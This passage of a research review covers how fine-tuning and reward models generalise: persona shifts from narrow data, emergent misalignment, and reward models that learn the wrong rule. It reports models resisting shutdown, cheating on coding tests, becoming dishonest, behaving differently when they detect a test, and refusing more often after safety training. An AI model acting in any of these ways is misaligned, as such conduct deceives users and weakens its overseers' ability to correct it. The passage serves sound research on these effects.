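| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
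| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method's error is less than half that of uninformed guessing, even for agents with more stages than any it was fitted to. Using only the last stage is clearly worse, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages increases the error only slightly on the held-out sequences. Brown and Young are right that order has an effect, but it accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

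The method could still be improved. When fitted to all the data, it had an error of 0.151. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that gives each object one score. Some of the gap comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, because scores fitted to each agent under that assumption still had an error of 0.125.

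Chance may explain another part. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. No method could predict such differences from the training sequence. Brown and Young reply that their many related sequences serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less so for individual examples such as the agent trained on a red diamond. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained identically, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so training with a single seed would almost certainly not produce such an agent.

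Brown and Young also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They hope the approach will eventually help explain how successive stages of training shape the values of the most advanced AI systems.

### Does coherence make larger systems predictable?

Coherent preferences make an agent's choices easier to predict. If the choices follow one score per object, a developer can estimate the 24 scores by testing some of the 276 pairs, then predict the rest. Without that structure, the developer would have to test every pair. Encouragingly, the agents' choices had this structure even though training did not require it.

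However, Brown and Young knew every feature that distinguished their objects. They could predict choices involving circles, which no agent had trained on, because they had fitted the circle's entries in S to other agents' choices about circles. Their method therefore predicts the effects of new training sequences, but not of features that nobody has measured. For a larger system, researchers would first have to find the relevant features, and the yellow-line agents show how easily they can overlook one. The method also needs a list of the goals in each stage of training. The maze agents started from random weights, so their list contained only one or two objects, but there is no obvious way to write such a list for a language model's pretraining.

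A language model that states consistent preferences may not act on them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models make fewer circular choices between outcomes, and that one score per outcome fits their choices better. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scores fitted to the choices of seven recent models correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the study also reports a gap between these scores and the models' behaviour.

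*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that the real test of coherent values is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B. The study tested models on 100 series of graded options, and the results cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test than predicting the more popular option. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, its rate of choosing A over C should be at least the larger of those two rates. Brown and Young's scoring rule always meets this condition, as in the example with rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. Every language model in the study violated the condition on every dataset, by more than random variation around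 any single ranking could explain.

These findings are compatible because a single set of scores can predict the more popular option over 90% of the time and still be systematically wrong about the remaining choices. Brown and Young's 89.73% is consistent with similar errors, and nobody appears to have applied the stricter test to their agents. The maze results therefore support the idea that goals can be predicted where a few known features drive behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the same method would work for a language model.

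## Fine-tuned chat models: a narrow habit or a change of character

A chat model starts as a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, from Victorian naturalists to anonymous forum posters. Developers then fine-tune it to answer as one character, a helpful modern assistant. If someone fine-tunes it again on a single narrow behaviour, at least two rules fit the new examples equally well. The model could limit the behaviour to the topic of the examples, or it could take on a character who would behave that way on every topic. Researchers often call such a character a *persona*.

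### Old names for birds

The clearest example comes from Betley, Cocola and colleagues, who published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* in December 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, on 208 examples for three epochs (passes through the data). Every question asked for the name of a bird species, and every answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

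| Rule | Asked to name a bird | Asked how many US states there are |
|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | Modern name | 50 |
| Old names for birds only | Old name | 50 |
| Nineteenth century throughout | Old name | 38 |

The training examples rule out only the first of these. The United States had 38 states between 1876 and 1889, when the telegraph was already decades old, so the model's answers do not fit one consistent Victorian character. Betley and colleagues allow for this by using "persona" to mean a set of behaviours and characters that may share only the assumption that it is the nineteenth century.

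Two other datasets had similar effects. In one, the model learned to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia, and then behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. In the other, it learned to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and began giving partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers examined this second model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more readable features. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. Some of the experiments also worked on openly available models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

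### What a person would expect

Someone who read the 208 bird questions and answers could reasonably infer either rule. They would probably describe the task as "give old names for birds", but if asked who wrote the answers, they might well say "someone from the nineteenth century", since hardly anyone today would use only obsolete names. The model's later answers fit the second inference, but a developer who only wanted old bird names would still be surprised by the 38 states. The dishes are weaker evidence for the broad rule, because plenty of people who cook Israeli food do not hold those political views.

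Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, which tested how well experts foresee such effects. They built thousands of small fine-tuning datasets that each pushed a model towards one of eight behaviours, such as answering as if in the nineteenth century or resisting shutdown. They then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours.

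GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 86% on the same datasets. This score overstates how well it identified the intended behaviour, meaning the one each dataset was built to produce. 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Giving that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance.

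The experts' low score shows that people can find these effects very hard to predict. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so the score doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning data would mislead people. Some of the effects also did not recur when the researchers fine-tuned on the same data again. Predicting what a model will do is also a different task from saying which rule the examples suggest. A person could infer "old names for birds" from the data and still predict, from experience with language models, that the model would go further.

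### How the prior decides

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayesian inference. Let D be the training data, C the hypothesis that the assistant is a nineteenth-century character throughout, and B the hypothesis that it is one only when asked about birds. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

P(C | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | C) / P(D | B)] × [P(C) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. The second is the *prior odds*, or how much more plausible C was than B before training. A third hypothesis, M, is that the assistant is still a modern one. A long run of obsolete bird names is extremely unlikely under M, so the data soon rule M out. But B and C predict exactly the same answers about birds, so the first ratio is 1 and the odds after training equal the prior odds.

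Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of M to C to B are 1,000,000 to 10 to 1, and that each old bird name is ten times as likely under C or B as under M.

| Data so far | M: modern | C: nineteenth century throughout | B: birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 bird examples | 0.0001 | 10 | 1 |
| 208 bird examples | Almost 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 208 bird examples and one modern answer about US states | Almost 0 | 10 | 100 |

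Ten examples eliminate M and leave C with a probability of about 91%. The next 198 don't change the odds between C and B. If B makes the answer "50 states" a hundred times as likely as C does, as assumed in the last row, a single example from outside the topic reverses those odds. A real model may need many more. Betley and colleagues say that neural networks perform only very approximate Bayesian inference, and they expect GPT-4.1 to have little ability to make clever deductions during fine-tuning.

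We still need a reason why the prior would favour C. It may be that fine-tuning penalises complicated behaviour, and "nineteenth century, but only for birds" is more complicated than C. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Turner and others, who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that keeping the bad behaviour narrow took a larger change to the weights for the same training performance. Betley and colleagues suggest running the same test on the bird data.

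They also suggest why the narrow rule might be more complicated for the model. GPT-4.1's pretraining text presumably included many nineteenth-century speakers but nobody who sounded like one only when naming birds. The fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the model probably had to rely on representations it already had. Betley and colleagues call these explanations speculations. They offer no general theory of which narrow datasets will have broad effects and think one may be hard to find.

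The Bayesian account is seriously limited because it can explain either result. If the model had used old names for birds and otherwise stayed modern, the same equation would have fit, with prior odds that favoured B. The equation correctly shows that the prior must decide between rules that fit the data equally well, but it can predict the outcome only if someone measures the prior before fine-tuning.

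### When the narrow behaviour is harmful

An earlier discovery by Betley and others has attracted much more research. They fine-tuned chat models to write computer code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. Most of the broad effect disappears if the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The code is just as insecure, but a character who writes it for students need not be malicious. This supports the idea that the model learns something about the kind of character who would give the answers it is trained on.

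The same study looked for that character in the model's internal activity and found a small set of directions that were present before fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

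Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, harmful answers should not become rarer with distance either.

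The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format but kept their content, for instance by turning medical advice into short computer functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They found that the direction associated with misalignment in one model could be nearly unrelated to the one in a model trained on data in another format. Removing the direction found with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

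The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the strongest correlation, and the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts. But the finding undermines the simple choice between a narrow habit and a new character. The rule "behave badly in conversations like these" also fits the training data, and it produces a broad effect that weakens as conversations become less like those in training. The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning draws on an existing representation of a bad character, but more strongly for some prompts than for others.

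It may also be wrong to describe what changes as a single character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ markedly in which kinds they showed.

### What governs how far it spreads

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined how the course of training, what the model was like beforehand, and the data might affect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Phi families on insecure code, bad advice about money, medicine and cars, and answers to chemistry questions from an online forum.

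In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The researchers then tried different learning rate schedules for training on bad financial advice, hoping to find a run that learned the advice as well but stayed better aligned. Some runs seemed to manage this on a set of 24 questions, with an advantage of up to 17 points out of 100, but the largest advantage shrank to between about 1 and 4 points on sets of 200 or more questions. The researchers caution that all their schedules may have led to much the same solution, so a better solution could still exist.

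Another possible explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Fine-tuning could have overwritten the safety training that made the model a harmless assistant. The bad behaviour would then be a return to habits from pretraining, not a new character. If forgetting were the full explanation, the fine-tuned model should give harmful answers to the same questions as the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues found that the two models' harmlessness scores on individual questions were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on average, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. The overall levels usually differed too. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models had not learned to follow instructions.

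The chemistry data also give some support to forgetting. Fine-tuning on the forum's most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on its most downvoted answers caused more. A bad character is a poor explanation for the effect of the upvoted answers, so fine-tuning itself may have weakened the earlier safety training. But the larger effect of the downvoted answers needs another explanation, and an obvious candidate is what the answers imply about their author.

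The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the question being asked. Zhang and colleagues could predict about 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful a model's answers would be after fine-tuning, using only its internal response to each question beforehand. The more a test question's representation overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change them. These results fit the view that models spread a behaviour because narrow data contain too little variety to show where it should stop.

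Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closest to a predictive rule. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, then measured how often each model did so within the training topic (p_in) and on another topic (p_out). For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If, for illustration, α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other topic about 31% of the time. If the first rate rose to 84%, the second would rise to about 54%.

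Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who found no better schedule. Changing which layers were trained had a greater effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. But flattery spread almost fully to other topics whichever layers they trained.

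The line also worked reasonably well for models that the researchers had left out when fitting it. In the median case, it explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. This is progress, but on a smaller question than the one Betley and colleagues left open. A developer who already suspects that unsafe advice will spread can use the line to estimate how far, though it would not have revealed that training on bird names leads to answers about the telegraph.

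### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If bad behaviour spreads because models favour broad rules, good behaviour should spread as well. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers wrote 15 descriptions of beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations in 12 subject areas that called for these traits, with criteria for a good answer to each conversation. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a baseline trained the same amount on the usual data alone.

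| What replaced 5% of the training data | Tested on | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in all subject areas, rewarded for beneficial traits | 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice | Better on 44, average gain 9.1 points |
| Health conversations only, rewarded for beneficial behaviour | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, average gain 11.3 points |
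| The same as the first row, without health and science | Health and mental-health evaluations | Gains similar to those in the first row |
| The same conversations as the first row, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 of the evaluations | No significant gain |

The health-only run is the closest parallel to the bird names. "Be honest and careful about health" fits the new conversations as well as "be honest and careful", and the model's behaviour moved part of the way towards the broad rule. On coding tasks that no honest program could pass, the model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. On a test of general misalignment, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The last row of the table suggests that the gains came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from the conversations themselves.

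Some of the improvement reflects extra caution. The first model in the table refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered. On evaluations built from real users' conversations, it did better on 14 of 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The gains elsewhere were larger, perhaps partly because the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. OpenAI was also testing its own method. The error bars cover variation between test answers, not between repeated training runs.

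Jagadeesh and colleagues think the gains may spread because different kinds of good behaviour depend on a few shared traits. Their data give this modest support. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations tended to rise together, but the average rank correlation was only 0.107, so the kinds of good behaviour these tests measure are loosely related.

Earlier training can also affect how far a later behaviour spreads. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score on a set of general alignment questions fell by 0.46 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 for the model trained on beneficial traits. They acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have given similar protection. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that earlier training can also increase the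 spread. Fine-tuning a model's default character first, with no special instructions in the prompt, made later fine-tuning under one set of instructions carry over more widely to others. The effect of a training stage also depended on what came before it in Brown and Young's maze agents.

### Intelligible but unwanted

The bird model's behaviour is much easier for people to understand than that of the maze agents that relied on a single colour channel. The phrase "as if it were the nineteenth century" describes its answers about telegraphs and states, and people use that concept themselves. The model arguably chose the rule a person would infer about whoever wrote the examples, but it went well beyond the rule a person would infer about the task, so whether it chose the natural rule depends on which of these counts as natural. Pretraining may make a language model more likely to infer a rule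 about the writer, because knowing who is writing helps to predict what they will write next.

Developers sometimes want a narrow habit and sometimes a broader change. It is useful if a model trained to be honest about health is also honest about coding, but a fault if a model trained on old-fashioned bird names also becomes old-fashioned about geography. People can make sense of both results afterwards, but that does not help a developer who has to choose the training data in advance. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach the model business skills had made it more dishonest.

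## Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models are usually trained on human comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many different scoring rules can reproduce the same picks, and the policy learns from whichever rule the reward model learned.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model r gives each answer a number. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

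P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the same function that Brown and Young used to predict their maze agents' choices. If r⁺ is the score of the answer the rater chose and r⁻ the score of the other, training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average of

loss = −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is about 0.127. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127.

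Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is 2 points more accurate than the rejected one, on a ten-point scale, and 200 words longer. One reward model scores each answer by its accuracy points, and another gives one point per hundred words. Both models score the chosen answer 2 points higher in every pair, so they fit the training data equally well.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A − B, scored by accuracy | A − B, scored by length |
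|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair, rater chose A | 8 points, 400 words | 6 points, 200 words | 2 | 2 |
| Training pair, rater chose A | 7 points, 300 words | 5 points, 100 words | 2 | 2 |
| New pair | 9 points, 100 words | 6 points, 400 words | 3 | −3 |

Both reward models have a loss of 0.127 on every training pair. On the new pair, the first gives a 95% chance that a rater would prefer A and the second gives 5%. Any weighted average of the two has the same loss on the training pairs, and an equal mix gives 50% on the new pair.

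Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs of answers. As with the tank photographs, this check can't show whether the model rewards accuracy or length if the accurate answers in those pairs are also longer.

### Why optimisation makes a tie worse

An image classifier that has learned to detect sunshine instead of tanks makes a mistake only when someone happens to show it a tank on a cloudy day or a sunny wood with no tank. But selecting or training a policy for high scores from a reward model pushes the policy towards any outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

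The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1 in 100 of the policy's answers is long, padded and wrong, and a reward model based on length always ranks such answers first. Users would get a padded answer 1% of the time without the reward model, but 47% of the time with best-of-64, because 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47.

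Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the policy itself and may lead it to write kinds of answer that it would almost never have written before. Developers commonly limit this by maximising

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. A large λ keeps the policy close to its starting point. This reduces the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward model, and it also limits real improvements.

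### Accurate reward models, failing robots

A reward model can rank almost every test pair correctly and still lead to a useless policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) showed this in three simulated robot tasks. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, trained one policy on its scores, and trained another directly on the true reward.

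| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each reward model gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so bad luck in training the policies does not explain the failures.

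In most of the training examples for the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth (negative once the spoon has passed it), the intended rule is roughly to score the spoon's position by −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both rules give −10. When it is 10 cm behind, the intended score is still −10 but the learned score is +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

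In the reaching task, the arm moved slightly faster on average in states with high reward. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast, at speeds absent from the reward model's training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as the arm's velocity greatly improved the policy. It also slightly improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, so the rules fit the data almost equally well, with a little evidence against the wrong one.

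Tien and colleagues also found that errors in the preferences could ruin the policy while test accuracy stayed high. Hiding an important input had a similar effect. When the reward model had no information about the food on the spoon, the robot's success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because it reached the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so only the reward model needed it, to learn what the preferences were based on.

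The reward models started from random weights and received only positions, angles and forces as numbers. Nobody who watched the robot would infer that the spoon should go behind the head, but a person shown only those numbers, without being told what they measured, might well have learned the wrong rule too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reward model can learn a bad reward despite high test accuracy, but weaker evidence that these models generalised unnaturally.

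A reward model can be flawed even if the agent trained with it performs well. Many systems train the two together, with people comparing examples of the agent's latest behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models trained this way and used them to train new agents from scratch. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer between rounds of comparisons made it run better but made the new agents run worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a skilled agent provides mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with.

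### Twenty-five versions of one reward model

Reward models built from language models start with far more prior knowledge than these robots' reward models did, but they can still diverge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which also set the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same human judgements, again varying the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

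The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles. The last task used labels on single examples, not comparisons. Within each set of 25 reward models, accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

The reward models often disagreed about which of 16 summaries of the same post to rank first. The table shows how often two models made the same choice. If they chose at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

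| Size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 70% | 45% |
| 770 million weights | 65% | 39% |
| 3 billion weights | 57% | 40% |

Larger models did not agree more. As with the grammar learners, the random seed affected which rule a model learned, and here the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

Disagreement about which of 16 summaries is best may overstate the problem, since several may be about equally good. The scores are a better measure of how much the disagreement matters. When a 3-billion-weight reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored them 2.21 points higher on average than a single random summary. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining seeds. So most of the improvement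 was real by the other models' scores, but a substantial part reflected the quirks of the model that chose the summaries.

These reward models did not all fit the preferences exactly equally well. The largest agreed with raters on about 71% of summary pairs, and two models can each get 71% right while making different mistakes. But disagreement between the models grew during reinforcement learning, particularly with a small λ, as the policy moved further from the kinds of summary that raters had compared.

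### What averaging can and cannot fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Suppose four of them give a bad answer −1 and a fifth gives it +3. The average is −0.2, so the policy is unlikely to learn to produce that answer. If all five make the same mistake and give it +2, the average is also +2, so averaging doesn't help.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested such *ensembles* of five reward models. They also tried taking the median or the lowest score, which makes sense only if the models' scores are comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this. It depends only on differences between scores, so one reward model could add 10 to its scores for every answer to a prompt without changing its loss. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that kept each pair's scores centred near zero. How the scores were combined made little difference.

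Ensembles helped. Each single model or ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then compared that pick with the starting policy's summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time for a single 3-billion-weight model, 87.3% for an ensemble with one pretraining seed, and 90.0% for an ensemble with five.

The benefit was much greater in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The next table gives the larger model's average score for the helpful assistant's answers (higher is better).

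| λ | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining seed | Ensemble, five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Reducing λ lets the policy optimise the reward more freely. With a single reward model, this made the answers steadily worse. The ensemble with five pretraining seeds did far better, but even it did worse at the lowest λ than at the middle one. The true results may be less favourable, because the larger model that judged the answers was trained on the same preferences and may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those preferences, ensembles still did better, but there were more cases in which further optimisation made the answers worse.

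Averaging could not fix errors that the reward models shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant answers contained lists, so raters showed no preference for them. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of answers contained lists when the policy was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of the five individual reward models. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the ones raters chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and they contained much longer passages copied from the posts. In the news task, the policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer chances for errors.

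McKinney and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in one of them. The original agent rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave places there a very high score. Averaging five reward models removed the resulting failures, because the errors were arbitrary and so differed between models and largely cancelled out. A bias towards lists or length seems to come from something the language models share, so adding more models of the same kind would not remove it. As with Wilson and Frank's transformers, agreement between models is weak evidence that they have learned the right rule.

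### From Python to American history

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets to study whether reward models can extend people's judgements to cases that people cannot assess. They trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second, where the right answers were known. Each test item contained one answer that followed the instruction and one that did not.

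Some pairs combined very different tasks, and the models often generalised well. Meta's LLaMA-30B ranked answers to US history questions correctly 84% of the time after training only on Python programming problems. On a version of Python with changed rules, a reward model trained on normal Python achieved 96% of the accuracy that training directly on the changed version could give.

To test whether the reward model had learned "follows the instruction", the researchers built other datasets in which that rule disagreed with plausible rivals. For these they mostly trained LLaMA-30B on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. One type of test item asked for a simple answer and said not to write it in capitals, but mentioned a $100 reward for using them. The reward model often preferred the answer in capitals. It also favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions or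 errors of reasoning, and it preferred correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for incorrect ones.

The last of these failures may be natural. If the training data contains no instructions to give a wrong answer, "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that follows the instruction" fit it equally well, and a person could infer either. The $100 result is harder to defend this way. A reward model that favours taking the money has learned to favour answers that resemble what a person might do, but few people reading the training examples would infer that rule.

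Clymer and colleagues found that the rule "choose the answer with lower perplexity" predicted many of the results, good and bad. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, so ordinary-sounding text has low perplexity. Across the 69 tests, LLaMA-30B as a reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of items but gave the right answer on only 66%. It also tended to do well on the datasets where the rule did well, with a correlation of 0.7. Good answers about history usually have lower perplexity than bad ones, so a preference for likely text would carry over well from Python to history. It would fail where the right answer is unusual, such as one in which someone turns down free money.

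It is uncertain why reward models prefer likely text. The preference isn't built in, because a reward model's final layer starts from random weights and would learn the opposite preference if someone swapped all the labels. Reward models may learn to use perplexity because it helps in training, where it picks the right answer in 78% of cases for the datasets that pair different tasks. If so, they should rely on it more when it works better in training, but the researchers found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, are easier for a reward model to pick up, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

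Larger LLaMA models did better when the two tasks were merely different, but on average they did no better on the tests built to expose a wrong rule. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. The largest model had 30 billion weights and is now old, so this trend may not hold for current systems.

The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the 69 pairs. The researchers chose them for variety and because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so a low score does not mean that reward models usually fail. The main measure is

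differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the second dataset after training on the first, Z is the accuracy of the perplexity rule, and T is the accuracy a model can reach when trained directly on the second dataset. If S were 70%, Z 60% and T 100%, the score would be 10%. A method that always matched direct training would score about 48% on average.

LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Betley and colleagues used for their bird data, scored 4%. The best method, which scored 12%, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones in the training data, then scores new answers by how closely they line up with it. It did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 pairs. Although LoRA generalised worse, it did better than this method when training and testing used the same kind of data (94% against 86%).

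### The same model, scored in two ways

Data and pretraining are not the only influences. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the preferences, the loss and the initial language model the same, and changed only how they calculated the reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

- Explicit reward: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)
- Implicit reward: r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

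In the explicit version, h is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent the prompt and the whole answer, and u is a list of learned weights. In the implicit version, π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_ref is that probability before this training, and β is a constant. An answer therefore has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Some developers train a policy directly on preferences in this way, without a separate reward model.

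The researchers first used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, which were always preferred, and four expressing disagreement. The rules "prefer agreement" and "prefer these particular words" fit this data equally well. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

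To explain this, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the reward for an answer that is not in the training data. They assumed that the internal representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

Δr(new) = c × h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where c is positive and h⁺ and h⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers. If the model represents "Yes" and "Sure" similarly, training it to prefer "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the answers share the same *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer leaves less probability for "Sure" in the same place. The reward for an answer can therefore fall because training has favoured another answer with the same meaning.

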